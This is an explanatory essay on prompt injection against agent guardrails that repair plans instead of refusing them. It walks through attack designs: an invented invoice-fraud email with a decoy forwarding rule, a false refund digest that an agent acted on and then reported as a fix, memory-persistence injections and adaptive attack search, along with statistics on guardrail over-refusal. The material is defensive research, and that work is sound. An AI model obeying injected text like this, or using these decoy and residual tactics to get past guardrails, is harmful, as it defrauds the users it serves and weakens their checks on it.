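# Attacks that aim for partial compliance: prompt injection against guardrails that repair instead of refusing

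## Prompt injection, guardrails and the three verdicts

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places text in material the software will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, and the text leads the model to do something its user did not ask for. The attack is most dangerous against agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop, using each result to choose the next call. An agent may be able to send mail, move money and change settings, so an attacker who steers one can use those tools.

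Developers defend agents partly with guardrails, which are separate checks on an agent's inputs, plans or actions that can change what the agent does next. Most guardrails have two verdicts, allow and block. Some newer ones add a third, repair, in which they remove, rewrite or replan the suspicious part so that the rest of the task can continue.

Repair saves legitimate work that a block would discard, but it also changes what a sensible attacker aims for. An attacker who wants three things from an agent and expects the guardrail to catch one can write the injection so that the other two are still worth having. This outcome is called partial compliance. The agent carries out only part of the attacker's goal, rather than all of it as in a full hijack, and usually still does the user's task.

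### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software puts the user's request and its own standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call request, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

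Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, give the loop a notation that makes the weak spot easy to see. The user sets a task Q. At step t the agent writes a plan pₜ and picks an action aₜ = (uₜ, xₜ), where uₜ is the tool and xₜ its arguments, such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment. The tool returns an observation oₜ. The software then adds all three to the history:

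Hₜ = ⟨Q, (p₁, a₁, o₁), …, (pₜ, aₜ, oₜ)⟩

The model writes its next plan from Hₜ, which includes whatever a tool returns, even the full text of a stranger's email. That text also stays in the context on later steps. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and Anthropic notes in its agent software documentation that the context does not reset between turns of a session. A sentence the agent read at step 2 can still affect step 9, unless the software has condensed the older history into a summary.

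### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because databases treat commands and data differently, and a well-written query keeps them separate. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and David C argues that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) makes the same point about agents, where an email body, a spreadsheet cell and the user's own instruction all reach the model as one stream of tokens.

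In a direct injection, the hostile text is in the user's request. Sun and colleagues write this as Q = Q_ben ⊕ Q_adv, a benign task joined to an adversarial instruction. They treat it as a stress test, since outsiders can seldom edit what a user types. In an indirect injection, the request is clean but a tool's result contains the hostile text, so the agent receives oₜ ⊕ Q_adv instead of oₜ. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described the indirect form when people generally assumed that the attacker had to type the prompt, and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat.

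Both forms differ from a harmful request, where the user is the adversary and Q = Q_adv. A harmful request contains no legitimate goal to preserve, so the guardrail should refuse it. Repair only makes sense when the same run contains both a legitimate goal and a hostile one.

Those two goals have become harder to separate. Early injections were often blunt commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email attack on ChatGPT that reads like a colleague's routine follow-up on a restructuring, with a few action items. Below those are instructions for the reader's assistant tool to take an employee's name and address and submit them to what the email calls a compliance validation system. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular user request. OpenAI adds that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually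 miss attacks this well developed, because the filter has to detect something like a lie, often without the necessary context. This also limits repair, because a guardrail cannot remove a passage it has not recognised as an injection.

### Where a guardrail can act

The four natural places for a check are the incoming text, the plan, the pending action and the output. Sources group them differently. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, has only input and output guardrails, and counts tool calls as output. Microsoft's Foundry platform for building agents has four intervention points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification has eight, and one of them lets customers inspect the model's response, where a plan would appear, before the software acts on it.

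Where a check runs determines what information it can use. A filter on incoming text has access to the email but not to what the agent will do in response. A check on the plan can compare the intended next step with the user's task. A check on the pending action has the exact arguments, such as an account number, but a malicious argument can look ordinary if the check has no information about where it came from. A check on the final output can keep a secret out of the agent's reply, but it cannot reverse a payment because the tools have already run.

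Each of these checks covers only the traffic that passes through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent can produce an effect, and conclude that five of them bypass every type of control they considered except one in the operating system's kernel. One of the five is a background process that keeps running after the tool call that started it has returned. Their test runs covered only four of the 15 paths, so much of this work rests on analysis of the designs. But vendors' documentation shows similar gaps. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the tool checks in its agent kit do not apply to several built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands.

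### Allow, repair, refuse

Allow means the text, plan or action goes ahead unchanged. Refuse means it does not go ahead, and the task often ends there. Repair means the guardrail removes or changes the suspicious part and the task continues. A guardrail with more than two possible verdicts gives a graded response.

Not every product has the middle verdict. For agents in Foundry, the only response that Microsoft offers when a control detects a risk is to annotate and block. Elsewhere the middle verdict takes several shapes:

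- TRIAD, the system that Sun and colleagues built, returns PROCEED, UPDATE or REFUSE, and UPDATE sends the agent written feedback from which to revise its plan.
- *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) uses Pass, Block or Provide Corrective Feedback on each proposed tool call. The agent may retry up to a set limit, after which the guardrail blocks the call for good and alerts a person.
- *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) also has three verdicts, but its middle one asks the user what to do, so it hands the decision over and repairs nothing.

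Refusing and repairing are harder to separate in running software than these labels suggest. When a guardrail in OpenAI's kit rejects the content of a tool call, the software skips the call, returns a message and continues the run. Only a separate, stricter setting halts the run. Anthropic writes that an agent whose tool call is denied typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Refusing one action can therefore have the same effect as repairing the plan, because the agent revises the plan itself.

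A guardrail can repair an input or a plan, and the difference matters a good deal. A filter repairs an input by editing the text before the agent reads it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the model to rank him first. A successful filter keeps his education and work experience but deletes the hidden line, so that line never enters the agent's history.

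A guardrail that repairs plans acts after the agent has read everything. It has more evidence by then, because it can compare the proposed step with the user's request. However, the hostile text is already in Hₜ and remains available to every later plan, and Sun and colleagues concede that it cannot simply be removed from the agent's context. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the model can correct a denied call using the guardrail's feedback, or the guardrail, which is written in the proof language Lean, can repair the call itself and supply a proof.

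### Measuring a guardrail

Researchers usually report three rates, each a share of N test cases. Sun and colleagues define them as follows:

- Attack success rate = N_att / N, where N_att counts the cases in which the agent executes one of the attacker's tools at any step, even if it later backs out.
- Task success rate = N_orig / N, where N_orig counts the cases in which the agent fully completes the user's original task under attack. Half a task counts as nothing.
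- Refusal rate = N_refuse / N, where N_refuse counts the cases in which the agent declines.

A guardrail that refuses everything reduces both the attack success rate and the task success rate to zero. Sun and colleagues measured something close to this when they tested TS-Guard, a guardrail from another research system, against indirect injections within their own framework, with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as the agent.

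| Indirect injection, Qwen3-32B | Attack success | Task success | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 99.49% | 1.57% | 0.34% |
| TS-Guard in the framework of Sun and colleagues | 4.24% | 0.59% | 94.63% |
| Refusing everything (by definition) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The user does about equally badly in all three rows. Without a guardrail the agent drops the user's task for the attacker's, and with TS-Guard it drops both. The comparison is slightly unfair to TS-Guard, which refused about half the cases and completed 16% of the tasks when it ran in the system its makers designed for it. Still, other work has found the same pattern. *Kairos* (2026) reports that two defences kept attack success low on a set of open-ended tasks, but only 0.6% and 5.8% of those tasks were completed under attack.

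Some papers measure utility only when no attack is present. *AgentArmor* (2025) does this on the grounds that its defence rejects the whole run when it detects an injection, so a comparison under attack would put it at a disadvantage. A high utility score measured this way doesn't show whether a user under attack gets anything done.

Another weakness of the attack success rate is that it depends on what the scorer counts as success. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The rate was 21.7% when the agent only had to use the tool the attacker wanted, and 1.2% when the arguments also had to match the attacker's goal. The rates differed because the user's task often needed the same tool, so the first method counted agents as compromised even when they had ignored the injection and done their job.

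### An invoice for 1,200 euros

An invented case shows how verdicts and scores interact. A small company uses an agent to handle its bills. The agent can read and send mail, look up past payments, make new ones and change mailbox settings. An employee tells it to read a supplier's email and pay the 1,200-euro invoice. An attacker has got into the supplier's mailbox and added three requests to the message: pay into a different account from now on, send back the payment history, and set up a rule that forwards the company's incoming mail to an outside address.

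The forwarding rule stands out because nobody needs one to pay a bill. The agent could not have created it under least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its current task needs. Real suppliers do make the other two requests, because firms change banks and reconcile their books. The guardrail removes the forwarding rule and lets the task continue.

The attacker's remaining influence is the residual, and it can take several forms here:

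- An altered value. The agent pays the right amount for the right invoice, into the attacker's account.
- Leaked data. The agent mails out the payment history, and no later check can bring it back.
- A leftover step. The agent looks up the payment history, which the invoice did not require. Even if something stops the mailing, the records are now in the agent's context.
- A changed state. The agent saves the new account as the supplier's default, so next month's payment goes there too, with no further injection.
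- The text itself. If the guardrail repaired the plan and left the email alone, all three requests are still in the history. If it repaired the email, the two that it passed over are.

None of this is certain, because a careful model might flag the new account, or a second check might compare it with the one on file.

Suppose the agent sends the 1,200 euros to the attacker but does nothing else he asked for. A scorer that counts attacker tools, as Sun and colleagues do, would find none, because the payment tool belongs to the user's task. If the scorer judges that task by the tools the agent used, it would also mark the invoice as paid. Shaw's method checks the arguments passed to tools, so it could catch the wrong account number. But the tester decides whether an attack must meet all of its conditions to succeed or any one of them, and a tester who chose "all" would record this run as a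 failed attack.

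## What an attacker can gain without taking over the agent

The attacker in the invoice case never controlled the agent. He wrote an email, the company's software acted on it, and the guardrail removed one of his three requests. How well he did depends on what he wanted, what he knew beforehand and what he could access. Security researchers state their assumptions about these factors in a threat model.

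### The attacker's position

The attacker can do little more than write text that the agent will read. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists six places where that text can go: the skills an agent loads (reusable files of instructions), the descriptions of its tools, the results those tools return, its memory, existing files and files the attacker creates. The attacker in this paper cannot change the model, the tools' code or the agent's permissions, and cannot call a tool directly, so the agent itself has to carry out any harmful act, using permissions it already has.

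The papers differ more in what they assume the attacker knows. The attacker in Sun and colleagues has no access to the agent's parameters or architecture and uses ready-made templates. Liu and colleagues let the attacker test and revise his text on a comparable agent as often as he likes, but he can't change it once the real run begins. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 64 attempts on the same task, and the attacker revises after each failure based on how the agent responded. To exploit a repair, an attacker also needs some idea of what the guardrail removes and what it leaves. He can get that by testing against a public guardrail, such as the one whose code Sun and colleagues have published.

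Researchers usually fix one target in advance and score each attack as a success or a failure. But an attacker who wanted both a payment and a mailbox rule will still take the payment alone. A smaller goal can also be more likely to succeed. It can use tools that the task already needs, which makes the attack hard to distinguish from legitimate work, and users who get what they asked for have little reason to look further.

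The repair verdict may be easy to get. In the training data for TRIAD, Sun and colleagues labelled runs as UPDATE when an injection had compromised a legitimate task, and reserved REFUSE for requests that were harmful from the start. If such a guardrail works as designed, an ordinary injection leads to a repair, but the attacker still needs something worthwhile to remain afterwards.

### Attacks that leave the task running

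Liu and colleagues built attacks to fit around a user's task and tested them on two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They started from 320 clean runs per agent, covering eight kinds of work, including order handling, mail, code review and accounts payable. A language model read the record of a clean run and designed an injection with a fixed target and a multi-step route to it. Further checks removed designs that broke the rules or were plainly infeasible. The agent then redid the task with the injected text in place, and a judging model decided whether the injection had achieved the target. After a failure, another model wrote a diagnosis and the designing model started again.

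One of the confirmed attacks involved refunds. In the clean run, the agent paid two refunds that the rules allowed and flagged another order as already refunded. In the attacked run, the tool's reply to the first payment included an extra digest, which claimed that the payment processor had returned the earlier refund on the flagged order and the customer had never received it. The agent checked the order, the amount and the payee against genuine records, accepted the claim and paid a third refund of $3,612.59. In its report, it described this as a problem it had fixed. The payment record still listed the order as refunded, so the agent had access to evidence against the claim. A filter that looks for instructions might have found nothing to remove, because the digest contained a false claim from which the agent itself concluded that a refund was due.

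After human review, 479 attacks remained, 240 against Claude Code and 239 against Codex. In 387 of them, the agent delivered everything the user asked for. In the other 92, it kept the workflow going but altered or shortened what it delivered. Only 62 attacks took two steps, the minimum for inclusion, and 180 took four or more.

These attacks are clearly feasible on ordinary tasks, but the figures don't show how often they would work, because the collection contains only successes. Liu and colleagues also excluded runs in which the agent abandoned the user's task, kept at most one attack per clean run, and gave candidates one to three attempts. The tools with outside effects were simulated.

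These runs had no repairing guardrail either, because the collection was meant to test an auditor that blocks individual actions. Each of the 479 attacks reached its whole target, so they don't count as partial compliance in the strict sense. They are still useful evidence because their targets were compatible with the user's task, and an attacker who plans for a repair would look for targets of the same kind.

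Browser agents behave similarly. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, 194 attacks changed something in the application the agent was using, and in 182 of those the agent also completed the user's task.

### Four kinds of residual

Liu and colleagues gave their attacks seven goals, which fit fairly well into the four main types of residual shown in the invoice case.

| Residual | What remains | Matching goals in Liu and colleagues |
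|---|---|---|
| Leftover step | An action the task did not need | Unapproved external action |
| Altered value | A needed action with the attacker's recipient, amount or content | Parameter tampering; workflow redirection |
| Disclosed data | Information that has reached an outsider | Data exposure |
| Lasting change of state | A setting, permission, record or memory that outlives the run | Access change; persistent context manipulation; integrity disruption |

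Integrity disruption does not fit neatly into one category because it covers both corrupted records, which last, and false statements in a finished report, which are closer to an altered value.

The third refund is a leftover step, a whole payment hidden among legitimate ones. A leftover step can also be as small as reading a file. Liu and colleagues exclude read-only operations from their auditor's review, since reading a file doesn't send anything out or change anything. But the file's contents then stay in the agent's context, as the payment history did in the invoice case.

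Any repair that searches for instructions can miss altered values, because a false notice that a supplier has changed banks need not tell the agent to do anything. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a filter that works by fixed rules, without calling a model. It replaces text with a placeholder if the text matches a known injection template or addresses the agent about its task. A separate rule does the same to any claim that a payee's account has changed, including the new account. This rule is sensible, but it would also remove true notices, and it would not catch a false discount, a false deadline or the false payment status in the refund case.

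An injection that makes a lasting change to stored state can cause harm in a later task. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack in which injected text leads the agent to save a conditional rule in its memory. When a later task meets the condition, the agent carries out the attacker's extra action along with the user's new request. A guardrail that examined only the first run would detect only a saved note, which is normal for an agent with memory.

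The injected text can also stay in the agent's history, as it did in one version of the invoice case. It does no harm until the agent acts on it, so it is better treated as a possible source of new residuals than as a fifth type. Recognising the text does not reliably stop a model from following it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. Models followed the injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74%) the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it.

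BrowseSafe++ also gives a rough picture of what attackers currently want. It contains 38,675 attacked pages, of which 32,187 carry injections that appeared on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The rest come from an older benchmark. About 43% of the attacks aim at an unauthorised action, 34% at disrupting the user's task and 18% at stealing data. Only 2% aim at a lasting change. A deployed browser agent's classifier had flagged most of the candidate pages from real websites, so the dataset probably under-represents subtle injections.

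The 34% is a problem for every kind of guardrail. An attacker who only wants the task to fail succeeds when the guardrail refuses, and perhaps also when it makes a clumsy repair.

### Decoys

A decoy is an obvious piece of an attack that the guardrail removes while a subtler piece stays. The forwarding rule in the invoice case worked as a decoy, whether or not the attacker meant it to. Decoys probably work best against a guardrail that makes one correction and then treats the rest as clean. They should be less effective against TRIAD, which checks the revised plan again before the agent acts. A person who reads that the guardrail removed something suspicious might also wrongly assume that the danger has passed.

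Attackers have already thought of this. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset from an email prompt injection challenge, lists "sacrificial bait" and formatting-based decoys among its attack techniques, though being listed is not evidence that a technique works.

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the idea in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, although they were studying data theft in general. They gave a fictitious banking agent 16 ordinary tasks and injected a request to email personal data to an outsider. They tried four versions of the request: the password alone, the password with the account balance, the password with the balance and home address, and the balance and address without the password.

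Five of the six models never disclosed the password when an attacker requested it alone. When the request also included other data, the models often withheld the password and gave the attacker the rest, in effect repairing the request themselves.

Bundling also raised password leakage, but unevenly and on very small numbers. With one companion item, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the password in three of 16 tests (18.75%) and Llama-4 in two (12.5%). With two companion items, every model except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaked it at least sometimes. Chance may explain why GPT-3.5 leaked the password with one companion item but not with two.

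This doesn't settle whether adding *harmless* requests helps an attacker, because a bank balance and a home address are personal data too. The models are also several generations old. One result counts against decoys, since the version without the password was the most effective overall, working on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 93% of tests. Mentioning a password may have made the models more careful about the whole request. If so, an obvious decoy can keep the attacker from getting some of the data he really wanted.

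### The expected harm of an attack

A simple formula shows how a smaller goal can do more damage on average. Let h be the harm if the attack works, a the chance that the guardrail allows it, r the chance that the guardrail repairs it, and s the chance that the harm survives the repair. In the remaining cases the guardrail refuses and the harm is zero. Then:

expected harm = a·h + r·s·h

The first term is the harm from attacks that pass through the guardrail unchanged, and the second is the harm from attacks that it detects but fails to fix. Two invented attacks show the difference. The overt one aims for a lot and is easy to recognise, while the modest one aims for a fifth as much and is harder to recognise.

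| Attack | h | a | r | s | a·h | r·s·h | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Modest | 20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

If the guardrail refused every case that it now repairs, the second term would disappear and each attack would yield 2. With repair, the modest attack yields 6.8 and the overt one 2.5. The gap comes entirely from r·s, the chance that the guardrail repairs the attack and the harm survives, which is 0.24 for the modest attack and 0.005 for the overt one.

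The formula treats harm as all or nothing, although a repair might halve a loss without preventing it. One fix is to read s as the average share of the harm that remains. The formula also counts a refusal as harmless, which is wrong when the attacker wants disruption. Finally, it covers only a single attempt, and small harms can add up over many attempts.

### When repair is still safer

It is unfair to compare repair only with a guardrail that refuses every doubtful case, because such a guardrail would stop a lot of honest work. A real guardrail with two verdicts has to sort the doubtful cases into allow and refuse, and it will get some of them wrong. Suppose it lets through a share q of the attacks that the other guardrail would have repaired. Its expected harm is then a·h + r·q·h, and the difference between the two guardrails is:

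(a·h + r·q·h) − (a·h + r·s·h) = r·h·(q − s)

This is positive when s is smaller than q, so repair is safer when fewer attacks survive it than the two-verdict guardrail would have let through. The size of the harm and the number of doubtful cases affect how large the difference is, but not which guardrail is safer.

For the modest attack, s is 0.40. If the two-verdict guardrail lets half of the doubtful cases through, its expected harm is 2 + 0.60 × 0.50 × 20 = 8, so repair is better, with an expected harm of 6.8. If the two-verdict guardrail lets only a quarter through, its expected harm falls to 5 and repair is worse.

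There is some reason to think q is often large. The guardrails that Sun and colleagues tested before building their own detected an average of 58.57% of prompt injections, so they missed about four in ten. That average covers all the injections in the test, not only the doubtful ones, so it is at best weak evidence about q.

False alarms can also raise q, because an operator who finds that they block too much legitimate work may loosen the detector. Among the general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues tried as detectors, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score and still flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Their own specialised detector did better, but when it screened the pages, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

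The harder problem is that s and q depend on the attack, which the attacker chooses. Suppose q is 0.30 for both invented attacks. The two-verdict guardrail then has an expected harm of 5 from the overt attack and 5.6 from the modest one, while the repairing guardrail has 2.5 and 6.8. Repair halves the expected harm from the overt attack, but it raises the most expected harm an informed attacker can cause from 5.6 to 6.8. A tester who tried only the overt attack would report a clear improvement. For the same reason, a low survival rate measured on blunt, template-based injections is weak evidence about the attacks that a repairing guardrail would attract.

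The condition covers only harm and leaves out the value of finished work, so an operator might reasonably accept an s somewhat above q if repair saves enough legitimate tasks.

### How much easier smaller goals are

Nobody seems to have measured r and s for a large and a small version of the same attack. The evidence is better on the simpler question of whether agents without a repairing guardrail comply more often when the attacker's goal is smaller.

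Using 1,024 tasks and seven agents, Chen and colleagues compared goals that alter only the agent's answer with goals that change something in the application. The first attempt on each task used the benchmark's original injection and succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of cases. After a failure, an automatic check reported which parts of the goal the agent had not met, one model diagnosed the failure, and another rewrote the injection. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 64 attempts reached the goal.

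| Agent's model | Answer-only goals | State-changing goals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.57% | 7.90% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.43% | 28.52% | 2.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.00% | 59.45% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.00% | 82.13% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.86% | 83.51% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.86% | 90.03% | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97.00% | 91.41% | 1.1 |

By this ratio, a state-changing goal against Sonnet 5 has to be worth more than five times as much to the attacker as an answer-only goal to be the better choice. Against Kimi K2, the attacker may as well pursue whichever goal he values most. The advantage of choosing a modest goal is therefore largest against the agents that resist best. If that holds more widely, modest attacks will become more common as agents improve.

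There are three reasons for caution. Altering an answer can be the greater harm, since a wrong figure in a financial summary could do more damage than an unwanted file. Few real attackers get 64 attempts at an identical task with detailed feedback. Chen and colleagues did not run the adaptive attacks against the newest models in their other tests, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a very different experiment that supports the same conclusion. The team, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, tested an open-source framework for building agents, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They combined 35 attacker objectives with 16 kinds of content, two formats and 13 ways of phrasing the attack, for 14,560 runs. The sensitive tools were dummies that only recorded what the agent tried to do.

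Three of the 35 objectives required only a particular phrase in the agent's answer, and the agent fully complied in 35.7% of those runs. For the 32 objectives that required a tool call, the rate was 2.5%. The three phrase objectives therefore produced more than half of all full successes, so the study's overall success rate is a poor guide to the risk of a harmful action.

Ying and colleagues also counted partial compliance, which few studies do. Two judges scored every run. One applied fixed rules to the run's record, and the other, a language model, read the whole record along with the attacker's objective.

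| Judge | Runs with full success | Runs with partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5.6% (819 runs) | 2.0% (298 runs) |
| Language model | 5.3% (772 runs) | 7.3% (1,060 runs) |

The two judges nearly agreed on full success, but the language model found more than three times as much partial compliance as the rule-based judge. For an objective that needed a tool, the rule-based judge counted a run as partial when the agent called the tool but got a critical argument wrong, such as the recipient. The language model also counted runs in which the agent left arguments incomplete, quoted the attacker's phrase, or changed its plans without finishing the attack.

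Neither count measures what the attacker gained. A transfer to the wrong account is partial compliance under the rules, but the attacker receives nothing. A quoted phrase may do no harm, but a change of plan that has no effect in a short test could matter in a longer task. The counts do show how much the usual measure, which includes only full successes, leaves out. By the second judge's count, the injection influenced 1,832 runs, and the usual measure would have missed 1,060 of them.

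### Attacks aimed at the repair verdict

As of December 2026, no published study appears to optimise an attack specifically to get the repair verdict, though one may exist. The closest published work has other aims. Sun and colleagues describe injections built from templates, with no attacker who adjusts to TRIAD's verdicts.

Researchers have run adaptive attacks against filters that clean incoming text. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a language model rewrites the injection for up to ten rounds, using a description of the defence, examples of past successes and failures, and feedback from its last attempt. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* includes handwritten attacks that address the filter directly and are meant to make it return the injected instruction as clean data. Both kinds of attack are designed to get the whole injection through the filter. An attacker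 who wanted to exploit repair would care about whatever text remained, even if the filter had removed most of the injection.

*OverThink* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because the attacker may gain something when the defence succeeds. It describes an attack that slows down reasoning models by planting an extra problem for them to solve, which it calls a decoy (a different use of the word). One variant fits the problem to the surrounding text, and a possible aim is to make the model's answer less accurate when the problem is filtered out, presumably because the filter removes useful material with it. The attacker gets a worse answer this way, but no influence over the agent's actions.

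An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to measuring a guardrail that repairs instead of refusing. A detector checked each page before an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read it. When the detector flagged a page, the software replaced the whole page with a notice and the agent continued the task. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but adaptive attacks still succeeded on 84.18% of tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 93.55% without the detector.

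Of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent, 848 got past the detector. The other 14 succeeded even though the software had replaced the page, and some of these aimed to disrupt the task. In the formula's terms, the search succeeded almost entirely by raising a, the chance of being allowed, rather than through s. This is expected when the repair deletes the whole page, because very little of the attack can survive. A finer repair would keep more of the page for the user, but it would also give the attacker more places where part of the attack could survive.

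## The case for repairing the plan and finishing the task

Deleting a whole web page leaves an attacker little to work with, but it also removes whatever the user needed from the page, which is why some people favour finer repairs. In the invoice case, the employee still had a real bill to pay, despite what the attacker had added to the email. If the guardrail refuses the run, the bill stays unpaid, and anyone who can get a few sentences into the company's email can block its payments at will.

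In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) object to "detect-and-abort", the practice of ending a run when a guardrail detects a problem. Ordinary and injected instructions often arrive mixed together, so ending the run over an injected instruction also discards the ordinary ones. *ToolSafe* also reports that many guardrails react to the mere presence of an injection. In one test, GPT-4o judged 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with injections in the tool results. It caught all 352 unsafe steps, but its 55.74% accuracy implies that it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones. An injection stays in the history after the agent has ignored it, so a guardrail that reacts to its presence would keep stopping runs that are going well.

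The guard model in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. It reports separately whether the context contains a source of risk and whether the proposed action is unsafe, because an agent that reads an injection and ignores it has done nothing wrong.

Another argument for repair is that a warning alone changes little. When Sun and colleagues tested existing guardrails on injected tasks, fewer than 37.26% of detected attacks were stopped, and the agent kept to the user's task in less than 2.31% of cases. Agents often try something else after a denial, so a guardrail that explains what was wrong at least gives them a better basis for the next attempt.

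### How TRIAD checks and revises a step

Sun and colleagues built TRIAD on this reasoning. Before every tool call, a separate model called Tri-Guard receives the agent's history (which includes the user's task), its current plan, the tool call it proposes and the list of available tools, T. Tri-Guard returns written feedback eₜ and a verdict dₜ:

(eₜ, dₜ) = g(Hₜ₋₁, pₜ, aₜ, T)

The feedback covers the user's intent, the agent's reasoning, the likely effect of the action, whether that action serves the user's goal, and any injected instructions in earlier tool results. The verdict determines what the software does next:

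- After PROCEED, it runs the tool and adds the plan, the action and the result to the history.
- After REFUSE, it passes the feedback to the agent with an order to call no tools and to explain in plain text why it cannot comply. The run then ends.
- After UPDATE, it holds the tool call back and passes the feedback to the agent, which writes a new plan and proposes a new action. Tri-Guard then checks the new proposal in the same way.

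In one of the published runs, the user asked for a review of the legal implications of a merger. The agent called a document review tool, and the result contained an injected instruction to open an unrelated client's records. The agent proposed to do so. Tri-Guard returned UPDATE, with feedback that traced the proposal to the tool result and pointed the agent back to the legal and compliance tools. The agent then proposed the compliance checker, Tri-Guard approved it, and the agent finished the task without opening the records. In another run with the same user task and a similar injection, an untrained guardrail also spotted the injection but returned REFUSE, and the user got no review.

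TRIAD allows at most three UPDATE verdicts per step. As the algorithm is written, Tri-Guard checks the original proposal and two revisions. A third UPDATE produces one more revision, but the software ends the run without executing it. Of 1,885 UPDATE verdicts that Sun and colleagues followed up, Tri-Guard settled 93.4% at the next check and 4.1% at the one after, and only 2.5% reached the limit. These figures are not a success rate for repairs, because the settled cases include those that Tri-Guard later refused.

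The algorithm saves only the final plan, action and result, so at the next step the history still contains the injection but not the guardrail's warning about it. The agent's revised plan may retain some of the warning, as in the merger run, where it mentioned ignoring the injected text. Otherwise Tri-Guard has to catch the same injection again, which it can do because it checks every step.

These checks take time. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the average step took 1.88 seconds without TRIAD and 6.98 seconds with it, and the slowest took 27.54 seconds. *S³* (2026), another system that tries to recover the task, also needed more checks when it recovered than when it blocked.

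### Why injected tasks get the mild verdict

Tri-Guard is a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B that Sun and colleagues trained on recorded agent runs. They collected 5,288 tasks, let agents carry them out, and labelled each run by a rule: UPDATE if a legitimate task was compromised, REFUSE if the request was harmful, and PROCEED if the agent stuck to a benign task.

The rule depends on where the hostile instruction came from and which tools the agent called, but not on how much harm the action would do. An injection that wastes a tool call therefore gets the same label as one that empties a bank account.

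GPT-5.4 then wrote feedback and a verdict for each run, and Sun and colleagues discarded every example whose verdict disagreed with the rule. Tri-Guard therefore never trained on examples in which GPT-5.4 judged a compromised run dangerous enough to stop altogether. Tri-Guard's standing instructions allow a refusal when no safe way to finish exists, but its training examples do little to teach it to refuse an injected task.

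This is a defensible choice if the aim is to rescue work, since the untrained model already refused too readily. But it means the attacker can largely predict the verdict. The algorithm also has no step that alerts a person. In the invoice case, the most useful warning for the company would be that someone has got into its supplier's mailbox, and a silent repair would hide that from the employee.

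To build StepGuard's training data, Zheng and colleagues rewound each unsafe run to just before its first unsafe action and generated two safe continuations, one in which the agent declines the action and one in which it recognises the risk and finishes the task another way. The resulting guard model cut average attack success by 77.3% relative to no guardrail and lowered utility by 2.8 percentage points.

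### The results

Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD on injected tasks from Agent Security Bench, which pairs 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions for a total of 2,040 cases. A typical task requires at least two normal tools in the right order. They ran direct and indirect injections against four agents, based on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1. Newer models have since overtaken all four of these models. The averages over the four agents follow.

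| Setting | Guardrail | Attack success | Task success | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | None | 79.94% | 15.38% | 6.98% |
| Direct injection | TRIAD, untrained model | 5.56% | 26.30% | 60.66% |
| Direct injection | TRIAD, Tri-Guard | 13.04% | 64.52% | 24.73% |
| Indirect injection | None | 68.95% | 41.53% | 3.59% |
| Indirect injection | TRIAD, untrained model | 5.40% | 26.53% | 53.20% |
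| Indirect injection | TRIAD, Tri-Guard | 7.80% | 72.68% | 16.09% |

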